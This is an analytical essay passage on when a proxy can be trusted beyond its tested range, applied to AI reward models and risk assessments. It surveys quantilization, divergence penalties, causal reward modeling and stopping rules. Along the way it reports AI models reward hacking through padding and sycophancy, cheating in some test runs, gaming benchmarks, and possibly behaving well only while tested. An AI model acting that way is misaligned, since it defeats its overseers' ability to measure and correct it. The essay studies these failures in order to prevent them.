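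At the scale of galaxies, about 26 doublings of Neptune's distance from the Sun, stars move faster than the law of gravitation predicts from the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers infer unseen matter, while a few think the law itself changes.

The model assumes that the doublings ahead are like the ones already tested, which a change of regime would violate. It also depends on the choice of scale, which is a general problem for simplicity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a relation's simplicity depends on the terms used to describe it. If we define a new scale z that equals x up to 1 and 2 − x above 1, the earlier function g, which turns down after x = 1, becomes the straight line profit = z, and f(x) = x becomes the one that bends.

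Most people would probably be right to call kilograms a natural scale and z a trick, but they would be relying on what they know about fertilizer rather than on logic. The simpler formula can also be wrong, as the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy is near the speed of light. Simplicity helps even less with a reward model, whose scores depend on billions of parameters.

### Facts that license an extrapolation

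Knowledge of how something works can justify a prediction that simplicity can't. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton compares two inferences of the same form, one from some samples of bismuth melting at 271 °C to all samples doing so, and the other from some samples of wax melting at 91 °C to all samples doing so. The first inference is good because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. The second is bad because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton argues that such facts about the subject justify an induction, and that no universal rule does.

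Arjovsky's thesis similarly concludes that machine learning has no general method for predicting outside the training distribution, since assumptions that hold on some tasks are completely false on others. A useful assumption has to be strong enough to improve predictions but weak enough to be approximately true, and only knowledge of the task can show whether it is. For instance, people who train image classifiers often add rotated copies of their photographs, which Christiansen and colleagues regard as a way of enlarging the support of the training distribution. This works because people already know that a photograph of a cow still shows a cow when it is rotated.

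The fact that justifies extending a result to new cases also holds only over a limited range. The uniformity of elements justifies a conclusion about other samples of bismuth at ordinary pressure, but not about bismuth at every pressure. Under roughly 17,000 atmospheres, bismuth melts below 200 °C. Melting a thousand samples at ordinary pressure would give excellent evidence about the next sample at that pressure, but almost none about the effect of pressure.

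Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with extrapolation from one population to another, such as from laboratory animals to people. Such extrapolation seems circular, because researchers would need to know how a chemical works in humans to know that rats are a good guide, and then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel proposes learning the mechanism in the animals and comparing it with the human one only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, which are much better at neutralizing the dangerous substance that the liver makes from it. Humans resemble rats at that stage, so rats are the better guide.

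Steel also recommends comparing late stages, because an earlier difference that matters should show up there. This saves a lot of work, but it is reliable only if every important path runs through the stage that researchers compare. An agronomist extrapolating to a huge dose of nitrogen could check how much of it the leaves absorb, but that check would miss the harm done by salts that stop the seed from taking up water.

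Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave the problem a mathematical form in *External Validity* (2014). Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and a doctor in New York, where people are older, wants to know the average effect there. If age is the only relevant difference, the doctor can keep the effect measured at each age and substitute New York's ages:

P*(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(y given do(x), z) × P*(z)

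Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is age. The notation do(x) means that someone sets x by intervention, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in people under 60 and by 30 points in older people. If a fifth of people in Los Angeles are over 60, the average gain there is 14 points. If half of people in New York are over 60, the average gain is 20 points.

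Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. The diagram then shows whether a formula can transfer the result from one to the other. But leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both places. People could apply the method to an extreme dose by treating the extreme as the second place. They would then assume what they wanted to show if they left the crop's response to nitrogen unmarked, and if they marked it, no formula could recover the effect without data from the extreme. The formula also needs a measured effect for every treatment and age it uses, and an untested dose has no measured effect.

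### Was the mechanism itself tested at extremes?

Sometimes a relation has been tested at the extreme, but in a different system. Physicists have accelerated protons to more than 99.99999% of light speed and confirmed the relativistic formula for energy there. Nobody has accelerated a spacecraft to 90% of light speed, but that speed is within the tested range, so predicting the spacecraft's energy only requires extrapolating from protons to spacecraft. Physicists have strong reasons to think that the formula doesn't depend on what the body is made of.

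Testing the parts separately can help in the same way. An agronomist can expose a few seeds to an extreme concentration of ammonia in a dish without risking a field. Such tests directly weaken premise 1, because they add relevant evidence beyond the tests of the whole system. But they miss any effect that appears only when the parts interact. If nobody has tested a mechanism at extremes in any system, appealing to it just moves the skeptical argument from the proxy to the mechanism.

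The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, hopes to use mechanism to predict failures in AI systems. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the intended steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour.
3. Combine the estimate with a description of the inputs to calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
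4. Train the model to reduce that probability.

Winer's approach would infer the rate of a rare failure from the learned algorithm itself, so it wouldn't need even one example of the failure. If it worked, it would be a strong answer to premise 4, because models that behave identically in every test can contain different algorithms.

But it is still a research goal, and two of the steps bring back parts of the original problem. The third step requires a description of the inputs, and an optimizer or a new use may produce inputs that don't fit it. The fourth turns the estimate into a proxy. Researchers can compare estimates with observed failures while failures are common, but optimization would push the model toward a region where failures are too rare to compare.

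### Confidence that lasts for a while

People don't need certification to make a decision. They cross bridges and take medicines on high but imperfect confidence, and a gardener who is 70% sure that a larger dose will help can reasonably try it on one pot. Nor does the skeptical argument show that confidence at an extreme must be low. When the stakes are high, though, people need a reason for their particular level of confidence, and they need to know how long that reason will last.

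A 2026 judgment about AI risk shows why. In August, the AI developer Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models that covered February to July and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

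The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt limits how much the report can add to a reader's confidence. As a made-up example, suppose a reader starts out 80% sure the risk is low. If the methods would give a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, a low rating raises the reader's confidence only to 86%.

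The judgment that the risk was low may well have been correct. In the skeptic's terms, it relied on premise 3 being false for the time being, because models with limited abilities couldn't reach the states where misalignment would be catastrophic. But it gives little reason to think a more capable model would be low-risk, even one with the same motives and safeguards. If the judgment had rested mainly on strong evidence that the models wouldn't try to do harm when they could succeed, a gain in ability would have weakened it less.

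Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the same kind of argument. The first claim in its misalignment section is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another claim rests on extrapolating from experience with earlier, less capable models to more capable ones. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, as they did when Pan and colleagues enlarged their simulated agents.

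METR has sometimes stated the range its judgments cover. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside four leading developers, states that its assessment covers 16 February to 16 March. These dates are a rough substitute for a limit on capability, and how long the judgment stays useful depends on how fast the models improve.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If models would have taken a year at the old rate to become capable enough to be dangerous, they would take about six months at the new rate, or between four and nine months across the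 uncertainty range.

People also have to notice when the gap has closed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason, given in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, is that the models have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. Once models get nearly every task right, the score can't measure how much further their abilities extend.

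Another weakness of graded confidence is that people usually learn how far to trust their probabilities from cases whose outcomes they have seen. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true nine times out of ten on ordinary questions may do much worse on questions about systems unlike any before. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Good results on alignment benchmarks don't show that the risk is low, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

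## Choosing AI objectives that withstand optimization

If designers can't show that a proxy tracks the goal at extremes, they can look for an objective that tracks it over a much wider range, so that strong optimization does less harm. Or they can keep the imperfect proxy and limit how far the optimizer goes.

### Rewarding the causes of quality

Reward models learn from human choices, so they can learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.002 points per word. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, and length varies independently with a standard deviation of 100 words, the score's correlation with quality is 0.98. But an optimizer can still raise the score by 10 points by adding 5,000 words of padding, far more than it is likely to gain by improving the answer.

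Causal reward modeling is meant to make a reward model's score depend only on what makes answers good. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty to reward-model training that targets length, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and biases tied to particular concepts and demographic groups.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes CausalRM, a method that splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part. A second predictor estimates the reward from the non-causal part alone, and training changes the representation until that predictor fails. This step alone can't separate causes from correlates. If length predicts the judges' choices, it also helps predict the reward, so something else in the training has to keep length out of the causal part. The paper reports that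 its reward models were less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

Testing for padding and flattery is useful because they are among the first things an optimizer finds. But a test for these two known biases can't show that the model ignores incidental features nobody has measured. The work on invariant risk minimization found that even many environments can fail to expose such features.

The paper also targets the causes of human preference, which are not always the causes of quality. People may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, and a reward model that correctly learned this cause would reward convincing errors. A feature that does improve answers, such as detail, may help only up to a point, as nitrogen helps wheat.

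An imperfect reward model may still be good enough if it lacks the errors that are easiest to exploit, because developers could then optimize harder before the remaining errors make results worse. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimization. Developers would still need to measure the improved model's limit.

### Definitions that keep their meaning

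The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks some objectives can withstand any amount of optimization because their mathematical definitions match the intended concepts so closely. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he calls such definitions "true names".

Wentworth's example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but a clever adversary could still learn something from the radio signal. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but a listener who receives 0 knows that the internal signal is 0, and one who receives 1 knows that it is either −1 or 1.

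If the designers instead require zero mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals, receiving the radio signal doesn't change the probability of any internal signal. No method of analysing the radio signal can then do better than guessing. This follows from the definition of mutual information, so it holds even for methods nobody has invented, and the designers don't need to test the strongest ones.

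The best way to recognize such a definition without testing it at extremes is by proof. Wentworth's "acid test" is to show, both mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Wentworth suggests looking for definitions that fit many different instances of a concept, and adds in the post's comments that a good definition has robust relations with other concepts. For example, one reason to trust the modern notion of force is the relation force = mass × acceleration.

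However, that relation also illustrates the difficulty. It passed every test for about two centuries, but it fails near the speed of light. At 90% of light speed, an object needs about 12 times the force that the formula predicts for the same forward acceleration. A relation supported mainly by experiments is no more trustworthy outside the tested range than any other extrapolation.

A critic in the comments objects that nobody can confirm zero mutual information. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, the results appear to share information, although the coins are independent. Wentworth replies that approximation isn't the problem. If the proxy is always within ε of the goal in the states the optimizer can reach, the state that maximizes the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy could be ε too low for the best state and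 ε too high for the chosen one.

The reply is correct, but limited tests can't establish what happens "in any state the optimizer can reach." Another commenter suggests building a thick enough lead wall around the device, which would work because physics limits how much of a radio signal gets through lead. A third points out that the device might also leak information through vibrations that the designers left out of their model. A proof can rule out every attack on the outputs it includes, but the device may have other outputs that nobody thought of.

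A true name therefore replaces one very broad assumption with several narrower ones that are often easier to check. This is a large improvement for information leaks, but nobody yet has a definition of human goals to start from. Wentworth and others are working on more basic concepts first, such as optimization, goals and abstraction.

Wentworth accepts that people sometimes find robust solutions without any theory. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory made tiny nails when its target was the number of nails and huge ones when its target was their weight. But markets and reputations led other manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. Markets also went badly wrong many times before then, which is much less acceptable if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

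### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

Quantilization takes the other approach, which is to accept the proxy's errors and limit how strongly an agent can exploit them. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer doesn't take the action with the highest score. It works like this:

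1. Start with a trusted distribution over actions, for example one based on how likely a person would be to take each action.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy scores.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the trusted distribution.

Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a. The quantilizer never takes an action outside the top fraction, and it takes each action inside with probability at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, and harm is never negative, then

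expected harm ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the trusted distribution's expected harm

With q = 0.01, expected harm can therefore rise at most 100-fold. If a person would cause a particular disaster once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10 million. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful.

Best-of-100 selection also makes each output at most 100 times as likely, but a quantilizer with the same limit achieves a higher average proxy score. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other method with this limit achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer.

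*Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule by assuming that the proxy overrates actions by at most k on average under the trusted distribution. The proxy then overrates a quantilizer's actions by at most k/q on average, so their average goal value is at least their average proxy score minus k/q. The table shows this guarantee for k = 0.02 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

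| Fraction, q | Average proxy score | Largest average overrating, k/q | Guaranteed average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | 4.00 | −1.11 |

The best guarantee comes from choosing a fraction of about 5%. As the fraction shrinks further, the possible error grows faster than the score. If k were unknown, nobody could tell which fraction to choose.

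### Whether the trusted distribution deserves trust

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But the essay also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

For an AI agent, the obvious choice of trusted distribution for a quantilizer is the agent's own behavior before further optimization. But even the best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs. With q = 0.01, the guarantee allows cheating to become up to 100 times as frequent, reaching 80% of runs, so it offers hardly any protection. The trusted distribution therefore needs to be much safer than the behavior people want in the end.

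Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when an agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and picks from the top 10% each time. A sequence of actions, and any harm that depends on the whole sequence, can become 10 billion times as likely as before. If the harms of separate decisions add up, expected harm can still rise at most tenfold. Choosing from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans also keeps the limit at tenfold, but makes good plans much harder to find.

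The blog post *When to use quantilization* examines the assumption that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful. If hidden effects can also be enormously good, the trusted distribution's average may look fine only because good and bad effects cancel. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but an agent that picks from the top half by proxy score might pick only harmful actions. In that case, only imitation (q = 1) keeps the guarantee. But if hidden harm has a known upper limit that people can accept, they may do better by maximizing the proxy.

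Most tasks fit neither extreme. Wording an email probably has few hidden benefits worth billions, whereas running a government has large effects, both good and bad. Quantilization is therefore most promising for limited tasks in which ordinary behavior is already safe and a modest improvement on it is enough. MIRI mentions a version that applies the limit only to a restricted domain, so the agent can still have a large effect elsewhere.

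Another common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work for them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if building one is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. But AI developers routinely build more powerful optimizers, so a distribution based on their behavior might not help.

### Penalizing distance from a base policy

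Developers more often use a softer limit. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and during training they penalize the new policy for moving away from a base policy. The usual penalty for language models is KL divergence, which can fail when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead:

χ² = Σ q(y)²/p(y) − 1

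where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after optimization. KL grows only with the logarithm of q(y)/p(y), while χ² grows with the ratio itself, so it penalizes very unusual outputs much more. Consider a chatbot that behaves as before 99% of the time but otherwise gives one bizarre answer that the base policy would give once in a million.

| Change from the base policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
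|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of 2 answers | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | 3.6 | 49 |
| Giving the bizarre answer 1% of the time | 0.08 | 100 |

The bizarre answer is the smallest of the three changes when measured by KL, but the largest when measured by χ². If that answer is disastrous, χ² is the more useful warning sign.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, and measure each in its own standard deviations there. Then

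gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The new policy must take only actions that the base policy sometimes takes. For quantilization, χ² equals 1/q − 1. The table shows the formula's guarantee for a normally distributed proxy with r = 0.8, alongside the result if the proxy and goal were jointly normal.

| Fraction kept | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in goal | Gain if jointly normal |
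|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

The guarantee holds only up to about 10%, but in the normal case the goal keeps improving beyond that. Developers who insist on a guarantee therefore give up a lot of probable benefit.

They also need to know r, the correlation between the proxy and the goal, and a rare disaster can make it much lower than tests suggest. Suppose that on ordinary outputs the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with the proxy. If one output in a million has a goal value of −1,000, the goal's variance doubles and the true correlation falls to about 0.67. A test on 10,000 outputs would include no such output 99% of the time, and would then still give a correlation of about 0.95.

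### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it also matters what developers compare when they measure how far a policy has diverged from the base policy. The usual penalty for language models compares the two policies' actions in the same situation. But small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

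They compared the penalties in five settings. In the diabetes simulation, the goal was the patient's health and the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues used the reverse, which is a less natural choice. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the goal |
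|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimizing without a penalty produced policies worse than the base policy in every setting, while adding a χ² penalty on occupancy always produced better ones. The χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the goal itself in the diabetes simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. A KL penalty on occupancy sometimes did about as well, so penalizing occupancy instead of actions seems to matter more than using χ² instead of KL. Penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that use tools over many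 steps.

These results are encouraging, but a major limitation is that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. They tried several strengths and reported the one that performed best. Their theory does recommend a strength, based on r, and χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual kind. That makes a bad choice less likely, but it doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the true reward.

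### Preparing for the worst reward

A pessimistic optimizer considers every goal that fits the evidence and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply this to all goals that have a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy. The correlation does not constrain the goal in states that policy never visits, so the worst case there has no lower limit, and the pessimistic optimizer must avoid those states.

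Elsewhere the calculation gives a penalty similar to the one in *Correlated Proxies*, but stronger when the proxy is weak. With both proxies in standard units, Laidlaw and colleagues multiply the penalty by √(1 − r²), while Liu and colleagues multiply it by √(1 − r²)/r. These factors are 0.6 and 0.75 at r = 0.8, and about 1 and 10 at r = 0.1. The second factor makes more sense, because a proxy that is almost unrelated to the goal gives hardly any reason to leave the reference policy.

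Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than the earlier one in several simulated settings, which is expected because it optimizes the worst case directly. The more informative result is that its average reward was also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations.

An agent can become so pessimistic that it does nothing new. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues also consider goals that are linear functions of known features. Suppose a traffic controller's goal depends only on journey time and fuel use. If both vary under the reference policy, the data limit how bad an unvisited state could be, given its journey times and fuel use. The agent can then consider going there, but only because someone assumed that no other feature matters and that the relation stays linear.

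### Stopping before the goal can fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a rule for when to stop optimizing. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is then a direction, and moving a policy in that direction raises the reward. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's.

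At first, training can move straight along the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, training has to turn and follow the edge. If it then moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the goal's direction, where θ is the angle between the proxy's and the goal's directions. The goal must rise as long as that sum is below 90°, but might fall if the sum is larger.

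With θ = 30°, developers should therefore stop when φ passes 60°. They can detect this from the proxy alone, because its gain per unit of distance then drops below half its maximum. In general, the threshold is sin θ times the maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. Optimization raised the goal and then lowered it in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Much of that loss came from stopping early when no drop would have happened. The rule is probably worth using when a drop would be disastrous, but not when people could easily notice and reverse it.

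If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. The angle depends on the goal in every state a policy could reach, including untested ones. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking experts to judge the true reward, but experts can do this only for outcomes they understand. Penalties based on correlation, by contrast, require knowing the goal only in states the base policy visits, but their guarantee no longer holds once the new policy visits any other state.

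### Too little and too much capability

Marklund and colleagues showed in a March 2026 paper how much information a safe fixed objective would need, and they also examined what limits on capability can achieve. They studied objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, such as whether it cures a disease. An agent that imitates human actions doesn't have such an objective, but it can do little that people don't already know how to do.

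They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold. The threshold lies between the value of random behavior and the usually much lower value people get when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective.

The amount of information is so large partly because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to include alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs roughly a million safe alternatives. Designers can fix any failure they know about, but Marklund and colleagues think there are far too many possible failures to find them all one by one.

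Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that the right amount of optimization can beat random behavior even when the proxy contains very little information about the goal. The theorem assumes that some of the harmless starting policies are better than others. A suitably limited agent can therefore be both useful and safe, even though a fully capable agent with the same kind of objective would cause a catastrophe.

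To see why, let λ be the optimization pressure. As in Gans's example, the limited agent reweights each policy's starting probability according to its proxy value M, here by a factor of e^(λM). For small λ, the goal's average value changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy and goal among the starting policies. Optimizing any proxy that correlates positively with the goal among those policies therefore improves the goal at first, whatever happens as λ grows.

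The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it. The improvement may also be tiny. And because the theorem concerns the average result, it doesn't rule out a small chance of a terrible one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability also limits the value people can get from AI. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, so designers don't have to specify everything in advance.

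### Testing again after each increase

Repeated testing can replace one weak guarantee over a long distance with a series of stronger ones over short distances. Flight testers do this when they expand an aircraft's flight envelope, and best-of-n selection is an unusually clear example. Choosing the best of 2n answers is the same as choosing the better of two winners from groups of n, so doubling the number of candidates at most doubles the probability of any output.

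Suppose people check 3,000 answers, each selected from n candidates, and find no serious failures. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Doubling the number of candidates can at most double that rate, so if it is below 0.1% at n, it will be below 0.2% at 2n. They can test again at 2n before the next doubling. By contrast, a single test of unselected answers would give no guarantee at 1,024 candidates, because the upper bound would be 1,024 times 0.1%, which is more than 100%.

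Going from one candidate to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and therefore about 30,000 checks. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, which a large AI developer could easily afford. But ruling out failures that occur once in a million answers takes about 3 million checks per stage. An AI judge could save time, but its verdicts would be another proxy. If the goal is a patient's health in twenty years, each stage takes twenty years to check.

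Training gives developers less control over the size of each step than selection does, because one update can make an output thousands of times as likely. Developers could use divergence penalties to keep each new policy close to the last one they tested, rather than to the base policy. That would let the trusted distribution grow as they test more policies, but it would not help if the agent behaved well only during tests.

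Updating the objective could make these checks more efficient. Marklund and colleagues describe three sources of information: designers can comment on what they see the agent do, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what people want. Karwowski and colleagues propose starting with an estimate of the goal and refining it when the remaining uncertainty begins to matter. Their stopping rule could show when that happens, so developers would not have to ask about differences that don't affect the next step.

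Using every test result to improve the proxy is risky, because developers who keep changing the proxy until its results pass the tests are optimizing against the tests as well. They can reduce this risk by holding some tests back and using them only to decide whether to continue.

Competition can make stopping harder than these calculations suggest. In Gans's example, a rival who selects from 100 candidates instead of 4 gets a higher proxy score but much lower quality. Customers who can judge quality will prefer the developer who stopped at 4, but customers who see only the scores, as they may when comparing published benchmark results, will prefer the rival.

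Caution also puts developers at a disadvantage when the rival gets lucky. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gave up at least a tenth of the reward on average, and a company may not survive such a disadvantage for long. An agreement to stop at the same point would remove the disadvantage, but the companies would need a measure of optimization pressure that others could verify. Counting candidates works for best-of-n selection, but there is no comparable count for companies that train different models in different ways.
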